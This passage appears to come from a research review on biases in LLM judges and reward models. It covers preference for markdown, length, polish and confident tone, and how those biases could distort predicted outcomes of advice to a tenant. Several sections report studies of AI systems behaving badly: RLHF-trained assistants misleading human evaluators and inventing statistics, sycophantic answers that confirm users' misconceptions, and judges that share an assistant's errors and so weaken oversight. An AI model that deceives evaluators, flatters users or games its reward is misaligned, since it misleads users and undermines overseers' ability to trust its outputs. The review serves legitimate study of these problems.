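A cleaner approach is to keep the content fixed and test whether the judge still picks one answer over the other. *Judging the Judges* (Soumik, 2026) did this with pairs of answers that should be judged a tie. The 50 questions covered mathematics, coding, factual knowledge, creative writing and following instructions. In the formatting pairs, one answer was in plain prose and the other used markdown (markup for headings, bullet points and bold text). In the length pairs, one answer was short, averaging 64 words, and the other was an expanded version averaging 178 words, which was meant to add elaboration but no new facts.

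Soumik summarises each judge's verdicts in a signed bias score:

$$b = P(\text{prefers target}) - P(\text{prefers other})$$

The target is the markdown answer in the first test and the longer answer in the second. The score b is the share of pairs in which the judge picks the target minus the share in which it picks the other answer. Ties count for neither side, so a judge scores 0 if it always returns a tie or picks each side equally often. On a sample of 30 formatting pairs, Gemini 2.5 Pro chose markdown 97% of the time and prose 3%, so b = 0.97 − 0.03 = +0.94. Llama 3.3 chose markdown 73% of the time and prose 3%, and tied on the rest, so b = +0.70.

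The first column of figures below covers all 50 formatting pairs, each shown in both orders, so its scores differ from those for the sample.

| Judge | Bias towards markdown | Bias towards the longer answer | Markdown choices in the sample of 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.76 | +0.40 | 97% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.72 | +0.24 | 90% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | +0.68 | −0.12 | 83% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.40 | +0.44 | 73% |
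| GPT-4o | +0.10 | −0.04 | 53% |

Four of the five judges strongly preferred markdown. That could be reasonable if markdown makes an answer easier to use, so Soumik and a volunteer read the same 30 pairs and chose the version they preferred. They picked markdown 57% of the time, close to GPT-4o's rate and well below the 73% to 97% of the other four judges. But there were only two readers, and they agreed on just 53% of the pairs, about what chance would produce.

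Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) found a different result in a larger comparison, *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*. They rewrote answers to 100 questions to add structure, such as lists, and collected three human votes on each pair. Four reward models preferred the structured version 89.5% of the time, and people preferred it about as often. Chen and colleagues (2024) had also found that rich formatting swayed both human and language-model judges. The preference for markdown is therefore well established in these judges, but it is still uncertain whether it exceeds what most readers would want.

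The preference for markdown also depends on the subject. Claude Sonnet 4 chose markdown every time for mathematics and factual questions but had no net preference in creative writing. GPT-4o preferred prose for creative writing, with a score of −0.45. Soumik suggests that headings and lists may really help readers with technical material. The five subjects did not include everyday advice, but a reply to the tenant is a short set of instructions plus a fact, so it is closer to the subjects where markdown did well.

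Llama and the two Gemini models preferred the longer answer, while Claude and GPT-4o slightly preferred the shorter one. With 50 pairs, chance alone could move a score by up to about 0.28 in either direction, so the scores for Claude and GPT-4o are consistent with no preference. Because 16 of the 50 "expansions" were shorter than the originals, the corrected figures used here are based on which answer was actually longer. In one summary in the paper, all five judges still prefer shorter answers, which conflicts with these figures.

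Soumik also cut 25 thorough answers to about 40% of their length and paired each with its full version. The longer answer was better in these pairs, and every judge chose it at least 88% of the time. Claude and GPT-4o could therefore detect missing content, even though they did not favour padded answers.

### Better agreement with people, same preference for markdown

Soumik tried several ways of improving the judges and measured their agreement with human verdicts on 400 comparisons from MT-bench. In the most effective method, the judge scored each answer on five criteria, reasoned step by step and gave a verdict, with the order-swapping check that Zheng and colleagues suggested.

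| Judge and measure | Ordinary prompt | Step-by-step reasoning | Combined procedure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4, agreement with people | 58.0% | 65.2% | 69.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, bias towards markdown | +0.68 | +0.49 | +0.73 |
| Claude Sonnet 4, bias towards the longer answer | −0.12 | +0.06 | +0.14 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, agreement with people | 66.0% | 66.2% | 65.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, bias towards markdown | +0.76 | +0.60 | +0.74 |
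| Gemini 2.5 Pro, bias towards the longer answer | +0.40 | +0.40 | +0.32 |

The combined procedure raised Claude's agreement with people by 11.5 points, but Claude's preference for markdown grew slightly. It also raised agreement for Gemini 2.5 Flash from 63.5% to 71.0% and for Llama from 65.0% to 69.5%. Answers on MT-bench differ in accuracy, completeness and other ways, so a judge can get better at assessing those differences and still favour markdown when answers are otherwise equal. The people who voted may also have liked markdown, in which case a judge would not have to ignore it to agree with them.

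Step-by-step reasoning alone reduced the preference for markdown in Claude and Gemini Pro, though most of it remained. It also raised GPT-4o's length score from −0.04 to +0.26, and the combined procedure raised it to +0.28. The combined procedure's criteria include completeness and depth of reasoning, which might favour longer answers, but they cannot fully explain the increase because the step-by-step prompt did not list them.

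Soumik advises converting all answers to one format before judging them. This would be easy in a study of outcome predictions, since removing the markup from advice doesn't change the recommendation.

### Newer judges penalise padding

Soumik ran the experiments between April and June 2025, and newer models handle length differently. In *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026) repeated many of Ye and colleagues' CALM tests on two older judges and five from 2026, including GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash. The length tests used 500 pairs in which both answers reached the correct result but one explained it more clearly. They padded the weaker answer in one test and the better answer in another, so that a judge that disliked padding would not appear unbiased.

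GPT-3.5 Turbo rewarded padding, as it had in 2023. All five of the 2026 judges penalised it, although the prompt told them to ignore length, and padding the better answer changed more of their verdicts than chance could explain. Penalising padding is not necessarily a mistake, since padding can make an explanation less clear, and the two original answers differed in clarity.

In *Evaluating and Mitigating LLM-as-a-judge Bias in Communication Systems*, Gao, Chen and colleagues (2025) found that padding slightly lowered scores when judges scored answers one at a time, which is closer to how a judge would predict an outcome. GPT-4o's average score fell from 9.12 to 8.78 out of 10. However, the researchers had selected the original answers for their high scores, which left little room for padding to raise them.

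If outcome predictions follow the same pattern, padding the tenant's reply would no longer improve the predicted outcome and might slightly worsen it. Lukassen and colleagues did not test markdown, so their results do not show whether the preference for it has also changed.

### Grammar, jargon and polish

Fluency is harder to isolate than length or layout, and there is little evidence on it. One of the earliest studies, *Style Over Substance* (Wu and Aji, 2023), had GPT-4 write 12 versions of an answer to each of 40 general questions. One version was correct but had the grammar mistakes of an intermediate learner of English. Another was fluent but contained several serious factual errors. Judges compared the versions in pairs, and the researchers converted the results into Elo ratings, which are used in chess and predict more wins for higher-rated players.

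| Judge | Correct, with grammar mistakes | Fluent, with serious factual errors |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 771 | 861 |
| Claude-1 | 904 | 979 |
| Human experts | 1108 | 892 |

GPT-4's ratings imply that it would prefer the fluent, false answer about 63% of the time, while the experts' ratings imply a preference for the correct answer in broken English about 78% of the time. For a question about ways to deal with stress, the answer in broken English recommends exercise, meditation and plenty of sleep, and the fluent one recommends ten cups of coffee a day. GPT-4 gave more weight to the facts when it judged accuracy, helpfulness and language separately.

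The best recent evidence suggests the opposite. *Measuring What Matters—or What's Convenient?* (Walsh and Ivan, 2026) examined a system that uses GPT-5-generation models to score students' answers about workplace and study problems. A typical question asks how two students who disagree over a project schedule could have worked together better, so many of the answers are short pieces of advice. The researchers altered 545 answers and rescored them on a scale from 1 to 5.

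Random spelling errors had almost no effect until they became extreme. The average score was 3.11 for the original answers, 2.98 when the researchers changed 30% of the characters, and 2.24 at 40%, where the text was close to unreadable. Duplicating the whole answer lowered the average to 2.82. More sophisticated wording raised scores a little, from an average of 2.89 for answers rewritten at about a third-grade reading level to 3.22 at about a thirteenth-grade level. The simplest versions were also the shortest, so they may have lost some content.

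Unlike an ordinary judge, this system was designed to ignore writing quality. Its language models only identify features of an answer, and a regression fitted to human ratings turns those features into a score. Walsh and Ivan work for the company that runs the test, and they studied only this system. Their result is good evidence that a judge can ignore poor writing if developers build it to do so, but weaker evidence that a judge with an ordinary prompt will.

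To test jargon, Bharadwaj and colleagues rewrote answers to add technical vocabulary, then rewrote those answers in plain language. People chose the version with jargon only 20.9% of the time, while the reward models chose it 47.5% of the time. The reward models were roughly neutral, so they failed to mark down language that readers disliked. The reward models' result may not hold for general-purpose judges.

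Researchers have also used predictability as a rough proxy for fluency. *Fairness or Fluency?* (Zhou, Luo and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a preference for predictable text explains why judges favour answers in major languages. Predictability was only slightly correlated with this language preference and could not fully explain it. None of these studies tests how a current general-purpose judge rates ordinary competent prose against a more polished version of the same advice, which is the comparison that matters most here.

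### Equal answers and clear winners

Soumik's experiment showed a strong preference for markdown, but when Yin and colleagues put professional formatting on false answers and left the true ones plain, their three judges still chose the true answer in 91% to 98% of pairs. The judges and questions were different, but even a single judge could produce both results, because a fixed bonus for markdown, like the penalty for hedges, matters mostly when the answers are otherwise close.

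Ignoring ties, a bias score of +0.76 means the judge picks the markdown answer 88% of the time when two answers are equal in substance. In the logistic formula for preferences, that corresponds to a bonus of ln(0.88/0.12), or about 2, for markdown. The table shows how often such a judge would pick the better answer, depending on how much better its substance is.

| Lead of the better answer on substance | Both in the same format | Only the weaker answer in markdown |
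|---|---|---|
| 0 (equal) | 50% | 12% |
| 1 | 73% | 27% |
| 2 | 88% | 50% |
| 3 | 95% | 73% |
| 5 | 99% | 95% |

A test built from true and false answers mostly samples the bottom of this table, and Soumik's pairs all belong in the first row.

Two versions of the same advice belong in the first row of the table by definition, and comparisons between different pieces of real advice often belong near the top too. For example, another adviser might suggest that the tenant send the landlord a list of cheaper flats nearby instead of offering a longer lease. Both suggestions are sensible, and the tenant's message doesn't show which would work better. If one is formatted as a neat list and the other as a paragraph, that difference could easily decide the comparison.

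Which remedies work also depends on whether the two answers are equally good or one is clearly better. Soumik tested the judges on 200 pairs from LLMBar, a benchmark where one answer is clearly better but the other is superficially appealing. Step-by-step reasoning raised Claude's accuracy from 74% to 87%. Judging each pair in both orders and declaring a tie when the verdicts conflicted lowered GPT-4o's accuracy from 73% to 62%, because a tie is always wrong when one answer is clearly better.

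Lukassen and colleagues provide more direct evidence that cues mostly affect close calls. They mainly studied typed decision models, which return a probability for each option instead of a written verdict. Across most of their tests, a cue reversed 30% of the verdicts that a model had given a probability below 0.6, but only 3% of those above 0.9.

Emotional tone was an exception. Rewriting the better answer to sound cheerful, sad, angry or fearful cut a typical model's accuracy from 99% to 42%. Both answers in those pairs were correct and originally differed only in clarity, which the emotional rewrite may also have reduced. Adding an invented citation to the better answer was another exception. The models chose that answer less often, the opposite of the result in most of the earlier citation experiments, and typical accuracy fell from 66% to 41%.

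A bias score, like a count of reversed verdicts, does not measure how strong a preference is. If a judge's choices are noisy, as assumed in the calculation above, only a large bonus could produce a score of +0.76. A very consistent judge could reach the same score with a preference for markdown just strong enough to break ties.

Typed decision models show how large a shift is. Emotional tone, citations, claims about majority opinion and the order of the answers each moved a typical model's probability by more than 10 points on 19% to 24% of prompts without reversing its verdict. However, those probabilities concern which of two answers is better, not outcomes such as whether a landlord will accept an offer.

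## Preference data and reward models as a source of the bias

Most judges are chat assistants with a grading prompt, so their tendency to favor markdown or penalize hedges may come from their training as assistants. If raters favor confident or long answers, that bias can pass through the reward model to the assistant and may then affect its judgments.

### People lean on a confident tone

People who cannot check an answer often judge it by how confident it sounds. Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024), in *Relying on the Unreliable*, showed 25 people hard questions about capital cities with only the opening words of an AI agent's reply. The participants chose whether to rely on the reply or look the answer up. They relied on the reply nearly 90% of the time when the opening expressed certainty and about 10% of the time when it hedged. They relied on replies with plain openings, such as "The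 answer is", as often as on those that expressed certainty.

In *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages*, Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou (2025) repeated the task with bilingual speakers, 45 for each language paired with English. They also measured how often GPT-4o was wrong when it expressed strong certainty on a multiple-choice exam. Multiplying this error rate by the rate at which participants relied on strongly worded replies estimates how often a person would rely on a wrong answer after such a reply.

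| Language | Reliance on strong wording | GPT-4o wrong when strongly worded | Estimated reliance on a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 66.3% | 11.3% | 7.5% |
| French | 54.5% | 16.0% | 8.7% |
| German | 61.9% | 15.4% | 9.6% |
| Japanese | 78.9% | 14.9% | 11.7% |

The two rates come from different questions, so the last column is a projection, not an observed result. Japanese speakers also relied more on hedged replies in Japanese than in English, so hedging protected them less.

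The people who rate answers for training show a similar bias. *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (2023) varied how assertive model outputs were and found that annotators preferred the more assertive ones. Assertiveness also distorted how annotators marked errors, so asking raters to look only for mistakes may not remove its influence. The paper also offers preliminary evidence that training on such preferences makes a model disproportionately more assertive.

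### How a reward model learns a style

The logistic formula for preferences given earlier is known as the Bradley–Terry model, after the two statisticians who published it in 1952. To fit it to raters' choices, training adjusts the scores to minimise

$$L = -\mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_c) - r(x,y_r)\big)\right]$$

where y_c is the answer the rater chose, y_r the one the rater rejected, and σ the logistic function. Nothing in this formula depends on why the rater chose it.

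Suppose raters compare 100 pairs of replies to tenants. Both replies in a pair give the same advice, but one is assertive and the other plain, and the raters choose the assertive one 65 times. Tone is the only difference the reward model can use, so it learns a bonus b for assertive replies. The loss is lowest when the predicted rate matches the observed one:

$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-b}} = 0.65, \qquad b = \ln\frac{0.65}{0.35} \approx 0.62$$

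The raters chose the plain reply in 35 of the 100 pairs, but the reward model gives the assertive reply the higher score in all 100. Training an assistant on these scores therefore rewards it for sounding assertive every time.

A reward model can learn to favour an assertive tone even if the raters don't. Suppose they choose purely on the quality of the advice, and the better reply happens to be the assertive one in 65 of 100 pairs. A reward model that cannot distinguish good advice from bad will learn the same bonus of 0.62 for assertiveness, while one that can will reward the quality of the advice instead. Style should therefore affect the reward most where quality is hardest to recognise, which probably includes advice whose success depends on facts outside the text.

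### From a slight lean to a strong one

In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) tracked length through each step of this process. They trained a reward model on each of three preference datasets, then used each reward model to train an assistant. The lengths below are in tokens, which are words or pieces of words.

| Dataset and source of labels | Longer answer preferred | Correlation of reward with length | Average length before and after training | Reward gain not due to length |
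|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT, human raters | 55.7% | 0.72 | 100 → 230 | 2% |
| Stack, votes on a technical forum | 59.6% | 0.55 | 203 → 257 | 53% |
| RLCD, generated automatically | 63.1% | 0.67 | 59 → 94 | 27% |

Raters on WebGPT slightly preferred longer answers, but the scores from reward models trained on their choices correlated strongly with length, which accounted for almost all of the assistant's improvement in reward. For most pairs, the reward models never learned to predict with confidence which answer the rater had preferred. When they did predict a large difference in score, they mostly scored the longer answer higher, even if the rater had chosen the shorter one. This fits the second version of the tenant example, in which a model that cannot detect quality relies on style instead.

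Singhal and colleagues then replaced the reward model with a formula that rewarded only closeness to a target length. On WebGPT, the resulting assistant beat its starting model in 56% of comparisons, against 58% for an assistant trained on the real reward model. On RLCD, the figures were 64% and 63%. Language models judged these comparisons and may themselves favour length. Such a preference cannot fully explain the results, because choosing the longest of eight answers from the WebGPT starting model produced even longer text but won only 48% of the time.

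Balancing the data so that raters no longer favoured longer answers removed the correlation on WebGPT, but also cut the reward model's accuracy from 61.5% to 52.6%, barely above chance. On RLCD the correlation only fell from 0.67 to 0.62. The imbalance in the labels is evidently part of the cause, but balancing the data does not always fix the reward model.

Bharadwaj and colleagues looked for several cues in 2,500 of the comparisons used to train their four reward models. Raters had chosen the answer with a list or similar structure 65.5% of the time when the other answer had none, and the answer with jargon 54.4% of the time when the other had none. The reward models were nearly neutral on jargon, which is much closer to the raters' 54.4% than to the strong dislike that readers showed in the edited pairs. In ordinary data, jargon may come with real expertise, which the edits did not add.

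The same experiment gives causal evidence that training data affect the bias. The researchers added comparisons in which the rejected answer had been rewritten to contain one of the cues, and trained the reward models further. The average gap between how often the reward models and people preferred the edited answers fell from 20.5 to 10.0 points, and performance on a general benchmark barely changed.

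### Reward for stated confidence

In *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024) added a confidence score to the end of two copies of the same answer, from 7 to 10 on one and from 0 to 3 on the other. A reward model and a model trained directly on preferences both consistently favoured the copy with the higher score, whether raters had originally chosen or rejected the answer. Assistants trained on human feedback also stated higher confidence than their earlier versions did.

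Verbal hedges have an effect similar to that of numerical confidence statements. In Zhou and colleagues' test of a reward model, as in EMBER, plain answers scored highest and hedged answers lowest. The averages were 4.03 for plain answers, 0.82 for answers that expressed certainty, and −1.86 for hedged answers.

The bias has persisted in newer reward models. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five, including the leader on a major benchmark. They put "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" in front of answers to questions on mathematics, general knowledge and common sense. All five models scored a wrong answer higher without the hedge than with it, although the hedged version is less misleading. When the correct answer had the hedge, accuracy fell by an average of 22.6%.

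The oldest of the five models favoured long answers, while several newer ones penalised them, sometimes enough to prefer a concise wrong answer to a wordy correct one. The newer models' developers had curated the training data to remove the preference for length. Lukassen and colleagues found the same reversal in judges, which suggests that judges' preferences follow changes in training, though it doesn't identify which change was responsible. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) warns that correcting length alone can shift optimisation pressure to related features, most likely expressed confidence and agreement with the user.

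### Making confidence depend on quality

Leng and colleagues propose two remedies. One is to train the reward model further on copies of the same answer with high and low stated confidence, so that it scores the high-confidence copy higher when raters chose the answer and the low-confidence copy higher when they rejected it. In a test on school mathematics problems, an assistant trained with this reward model had a calibration error 6.44 points lower than one trained the standard way, and its accuracy was 2.73 points higher.

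The other remedy leaves the reward model alone and changes the reward:

$$r = \hat{r} + w(\hat{r} - \Delta)(s - 0.5)$$

Here r̂ is the score of the answer with its confidence statement removed, Δ is a running average of recent scores, s is the stated confidence from 0 to 1, and w is set to 2. If the running average is 2, an answer that scores 3 receives 3.8 when the assistant states 90% confidence and 2.2 when it states 10%. An answer that scores 1 instead receives 0.2 at 90% confidence and 1.8 at 10%.

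Both remedies are easier to apply because they do not require a record of which answers are true, but they therefore treat raters' approval as a stand-in for correctness. If raters liked a piece of advice to tenants because it was polished, the first remedy would teach the reward model to favour high confidence in that advice, whether or not landlords accepted the offer.

Fein and colleagues found the direction in a reward model's internal activity that separates hedged from direct answers, and removed it. Afterwards, the reward models preferred direct answers on questions they had ranked correctly and hedged answers on questions they had ranked wrongly. The method also worked for length, but not for sycophancy.

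### Approval without correctness

Sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear, changes the substance of an answer, unlike a surface cue. It is a useful comparison because it may also enter a model through preference data. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, had GPT-4 describe 15,000 pairs of answers by 23 features, then used a logistic regression to predict which answer raters had preferred. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the most predictive features. No single feature changed an answer's probability of being preferred by more than about 6 percentage points, and truthfulness also raised it.

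In a test, the model of human preferences that Anthropic used to train Claude 2 preferred a persuasive answer that confirmed a user's misconception to a bare correction 95% of the time. Much of that may be a preference for explanation, because the bare correction gave none. The model usually preferred a correction with an explanation to the persuasive false answer, but on the hardest misconceptions it still chose the false answer 45% of the time.

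*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested how such training affects human evaluators. An assistant chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. People then had three minutes to decide whether it was right. After training on a reward model built from general human preferences, the assistant was hardly more accurate, but people's approval rate rose by 9.4 percentage points. The share of its wrong answers that they accepted rose from 46.7% to 70.2%. In a similar test on computer programs, that share rose from 29.6% to 47.9%. In one case, the trained assistant invented statistics, and the evaluator cited them as the reason for agreeing.

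These results depend on an unusual set-up. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the code in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* and found that the reward models were never given the passages. The assistant received passages cut so short that about 86% to 88% of the examples lacked the information needed to answer. When Chandna, Fluri and Carroll supplied the full text and used a newer model that reasoned before answering, training raised accuracy from 49% to 72%. They did this for only one of the three settings and did not repeat the human study.

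The flaw makes Wen and colleagues' experiment poor evidence about ordinary training, but it resembles the tenant's case. A reward model without the passage can only assess how plausible an argument sounds, and the same is true of a judge assessing the tenant's advice without the local letting time. But missing information does not always lead to misleading answers. When Chandna and colleagues restored the cuts but kept the newer model, accuracy stayed near chance and no longer fell as the reward rose. Other researchers have found that usefulness to simulated users can fall under foresight feedback.

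### Preference training or pretraining

In these experiments, some surface cues correlated with raters' choices, and reward models often scored answers with those cues higher. It is an inference that prompted judges acquire their biases from this training. Bharadwaj and colleagues found that GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro also preferred several of the cues more than people did, but this does not show where the preference came from.

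The bias could instead come from pretraining, when a model learns to predict a large body of text before anyone rates its answers. In that text, citations and polished prose probably appear more often in careful work than in careless work. A model could learn this association and apply it when asked which answer is better. Pretraining may be the more natural explanation for authority cues, since none of the reward-model experiments above isolated the effect of a citation.

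Some evidence supports a large role for pretraining. *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (2025) found that pretraining is the main cause of cognitive biases in language models, though it studied biases in reasoning and decisions, not preferences for style. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026) makes a similar argument about reward models' values. Sharma and colleagues found sycophancy in their model before reinforcement learning began.

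Other evidence points to later training as a source of the bias. *Detecting Prefix Bias in LLM-based Reward Models* (2025) reports that base models, which have had only pretraining, began with distinct preferences that converged once the models became reward models. Zhou and colleagues found that most assistants expressed certainty more often than doubt, while base models did the opposite. Yao, Parihar and colleagues compared 13 versions of models from different stages of training in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026). The habit of dropping a stated answer when a user objects was largely absent from base models but present in every version with later training. They also identified a second form of sycophancy with a different origin, so closely related habits need not share a cause.

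Researchers could use the same approach to find where the bias in judges comes from. They could have a model score the tenant's four replies at each stage of its training and see when the assertive or cited version begins to score higher.

### When the assistant and the judge share an error

Whichever training stage causes the bias, an assistant and a judge with similar training may overvalue the same things. An assistant trained to raise a score that favours a confident or authoritative tone will tend to use that tone in its bad advice too. A judge with the same bias will overrate this kind of bad advice more than other kinds.

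Suppose 70% of an assistant's recommendations are good, and a judge approves 80% of the good ones. If the judge approves 30% of the bad ones, an approved recommendation has an 86% chance of being good. If a shared preference for confident wording leads it to approve 70% of the bad ones, the chance is only 73%, slightly above the 70% chance before the judge's review.

Using a different model as the judge reduces this problem but does not remove it. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models share more errors when they have the same developer or architecture, but also when they are individually more accurate. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) also found a link between capability and shared errors, which was stronger in models trained to follow instructions. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) had 15 models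 judge the same fixed claims, and pairs of them wrongly agreed on 13.3% of the false ones. Errors may overlap more when one model judges text that another has written, such as advice.

A panel of judges has the same weakness as a single judge if they all favor assertive replies. If an assistant recommends an 18-month lease to a tenant and five such judges expect it to work, their agreement may add little evidence to the assistant's word. The landlord's answer would be independent evidence because it doesn't depend on a preference for assertive replies to tenants.

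## How wording could change a predicted outcome

A judge that scores assertive replies higher does not necessarily predict better outcomes for the people who receive them. Wording can affect a prediction by raising the judge's estimate of how likely the advice is to be right (belief) or how likely the recipient is to act on it (uptake). Raising the belief estimate is a mistake when tone is no guide to quality, but people may in fact be more likely to act on assertive advice, and if the advice is bad, that should lower the predicted outcome.

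### Belief and uptake

The following formula keeps the two apart. It is an illustration for cases like the tenant's, not a model from the research literature.

$$P(\text{good}) = f\,[c\,g_1 + (1-c)\,g_0] + (1-f)\,b$$

Here f is uptake and c is the chance that the advice is right. If the tenant follows the advice, the chance of a good outcome is g₁ when the advice is right and g₀ when it is wrong. If the tenant ignores the advice, the chance is b.

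For the tenant, a good outcome is a rent increase of less than 10%. The advice might count as right if the flat would otherwise stand empty for more than about two weeks, the break-even point, because the landlord would then gain by accepting the offer. Landlords can misjudge the market, so the tenant can sometimes get a good outcome from wrong advice or a bad one from right advice.

Suppose the tenant is certain to send the offer (f = 1), with g₁ = 0.8 and g₀ = 0.3. If an assertive tone raises the judge's c from 0.5 to 0.7, the predicted chance of a good outcome rises from 0.55 to 0.65. If the landlord hates looking for new tenants and would probably accept even when refusing would earn more, so that g₀ = 0.75, the same change in c raises the prediction only from 0.775 to 0.785. The prediction changes by f(g₁ − g₀) times the change in c, so even a strong bias about whether advice is right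 has little effect on the forecast when right and wrong advice lead to similar chances of a good outcome.

If a confident tone makes the tenant more likely to follow bad advice, a sound judge may predict a worse result. Suppose the advice is probably wrong (c = 0.2, with g₀ back at 0.3) and the tenant would have an even chance of success without it (b = 0.5), perhaps by talking to the landlord in person. Following the advice gives a chance of 0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.4, which is worse than ignoring it. If an assertive tone raises uptake from 0.5 to 0.8, the prediction should fall from 0.45 to 0.42. With these numbers, greater uptake helps the tenant only if c is above 0.4.

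The two effects can also cancel out. If the same tone raised uptake from 0.5 to 0.8 and misled the judge into raising c from 0.2 to 0.275, the prediction would stay at 0.45. A researcher who compared only the final predictions would conclude that tone did not influence the judge.

### How much tone affects uptake

Whether people like advice is a poor measure of whether they follow it. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (2026), participants preferred a language model's advice to a person's, but donated no more or less than people who received no advice. *Rel-A.I.* (2024) avoids this problem by measuring reliance, an observable action, instead of trust, a state of mind. In one of its experiments, 50 people read the opening words of an answer and chose whether to rely on it or look the answer up, as in the earlier test on capital cities.

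*Can LLM User-Proxies Stand In for Humans in Reliance Measurement?* (Wang and Hu, 2026) reprints the results for five subjects. People relied on 83% to 90% of answers that opened with strong confidence, 50% to 60% of those that opened with moderate confidence, and 6% to 15% of those that opened with doubt. The table applies the formula to the rates for law questions, again with g₁ = 0.8, g₀ = 0.3 and b = 0.5.

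| Opening of the answer | Uptake | Chance of a good outcome, good advice (c = 0.8) | Chance of a good outcome, poor advice (c = 0.2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doubtful | 7% | 51% | 49% |
| Moderately confident | 50% | 60% | 45% |
| Strongly confident | 83% | 67% | 42% |

A judge that knew how good the advice was should therefore predict an outcome about 15 points higher when good advice is worded confidently, and about 8 points lower when poor advice is. The effect is probably smaller for the tenant, because negotiating with a landlord takes much more effort than using a quiz answer.

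People do not always follow advice more when it sounds more confident, either. In *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs* (Wu, Jobanputra and colleagues, 2025), 304 people rated factual claims and opinions before and after reading an AI response. Detailed, moderately confident responses changed beliefs the most. Highly confident responses changed how strongly people held a view but led fewer of them to reverse it. A tenant who had planned to pay the full increase might not make an offer after only a small shift in belief.

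Hedging seems to make people less likely to accept advice, whatever its quality. *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) cites an experiment in which users accepted hedged answers less often but made no more accurate decisions. According to research summarised in *Tailored to you* (2026), people say they follow AI advice on health, careers and relationships, but they adopt moral advice less often when it is poorly justified.

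A judge would have to estimate all this for a person it knows little about, and the language models that Wang and Hu tested were bad at it. They gave the Rel-A.I. task to several open models acting as users. On law questions, people's reliance ranged from 7% after doubtful openings to 83% after strongly confident ones, while Qwen2.5 7B's ranged from 0% to 8% and Phi 3.5's from 69% to 88%. Mistral Small, the best model in a second version of the test, was still off by an average of 22.5 points. All of these models are much weaker than the best current models, so newer judges may do better.

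Credentials also influenced the simulated users. Mistral Small's reliance on strongly confident openings was on average 13.3 points higher when the prompt described the agent as a specialist in the question's subject than when it gave the agent another specialty. An authority cue could therefore raise a judge's estimate of how often people would rely on the advice, even if it did not raise the judge's rating of the advice's quality.

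### Confidence as a sign of knowledge

Price and Stone (2004), in *Intuitive evaluation of likelihood judgment producers*, asked students to compare two fictional financial advisers who estimated the chances that various stocks would rise. One adviser was reasonably well calibrated and the other was overconfident. In all three experiments, the students tended to prefer the overconfident adviser. Price and Stone suggest that people assume a more confident adviser knows more and is right more often. In the third experiment, the advisers' confidence did affect how many correct forecasts the students thought they had made.

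In *Cheap talk and credibility* (Sah, Moore and MacCoun, 2013), people estimated strangers' weights from photographs, received an adviser's estimate, and could then revise their own. Advisers expressed about 95% or about 30% confidence, and were either right or wrong on all five photographs. When participants never learned the true weights, they moved 93% of the way towards a confident adviser's estimate and 60% of the way towards an unconfident one's, regardless of whether the adviser was right.

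When people instead got free feedback after each photograph, they followed the accurate advisers more, and confidence had no clear effect on how much they followed the advice. They rated confident advisers who were wrong as the least credible. In a third condition, participants could give up a lottery ticket to check the adviser's accuracy. Confidence made them less likely to check, though checking would have exposed a bad adviser. They checked an average of 0.63 of the five photographs when the adviser was confident, compared with 1.58 when the adviser was unconfident.

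A judge that predicts the tenant's outcome in advance is like a participant who received no feedback. Hindsight feedback resembles the condition in which people learned the true weights. A language model may not respond to confidence as students do, but its training text contains many human judgements of this kind.

### Whether the bias would pass through, grow or shrink

Suppose the tenant has already sent the offer, so the tone can't change whether the advice is followed. If an assertive tone raises the judge's estimate that the advice is right by 20 percentage points, and g₁ − g₀ is 0.5, the predicted chance of a good outcome should rise by 10 points. A rise of that size means the bias has carried over to the prediction, a larger one means it has grown, and a smaller one means it has shrunk.

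A bias in how the judge rates advice would also affect the outcome it predicts if it uses one impression of how sound the advice is for both tasks. Psychologists call the influence of an overall impression on separate judgements the halo effect. In *The Halo Effect*, Nisbett and Wilson (1977) showed 118 students one of two interviews with the same Belgian lecturer, who acted warm in one and cold in the other. Students who saw the warm version found his appearance, mannerisms and accent more appealing. Another group watched the interviews without sound and rated his appearance and mannerisms almost equally in both, so the difference came from what he said rather than how he looked. Most students denied that liking him had affected their ratings.

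Similarly, *Large Language Models are Inconsistent and Biased Evaluators* (2024) found that when GPT-3.5 gave a summary several scores at once, its coherence score depended on the scores it had just given for other qualities. For this reason, *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) has its judges assess one criterion at a time. But a cue can also raise some scores and lower others. In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026), labels that attributed research proposals to the judge itself raised the scores for novelty, excitement and overall quality but lowered the score for feasibility. Feasibility is the closest of these to a prediction of success, so bias in general scores does not reliably indicate bias in forecasts.

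The bias might instead grow, because outcomes are vaguer than correctness. In *Representativeness Revisited*, Kahneman and Frederick (2002) propose that people often answer a difficult question by substituting an easier one, which they call attribute substitution. A judge asked whether the landlord will agree might in effect answer whether the reply sounds like good advice. Its prediction would then change with tone even when right and wrong advice lead to nearly the same result. In the earlier example with g₀ = 0.75, the formula allows a rise of only 1 point, so a rise of 10 would be a clear sign of substitution.

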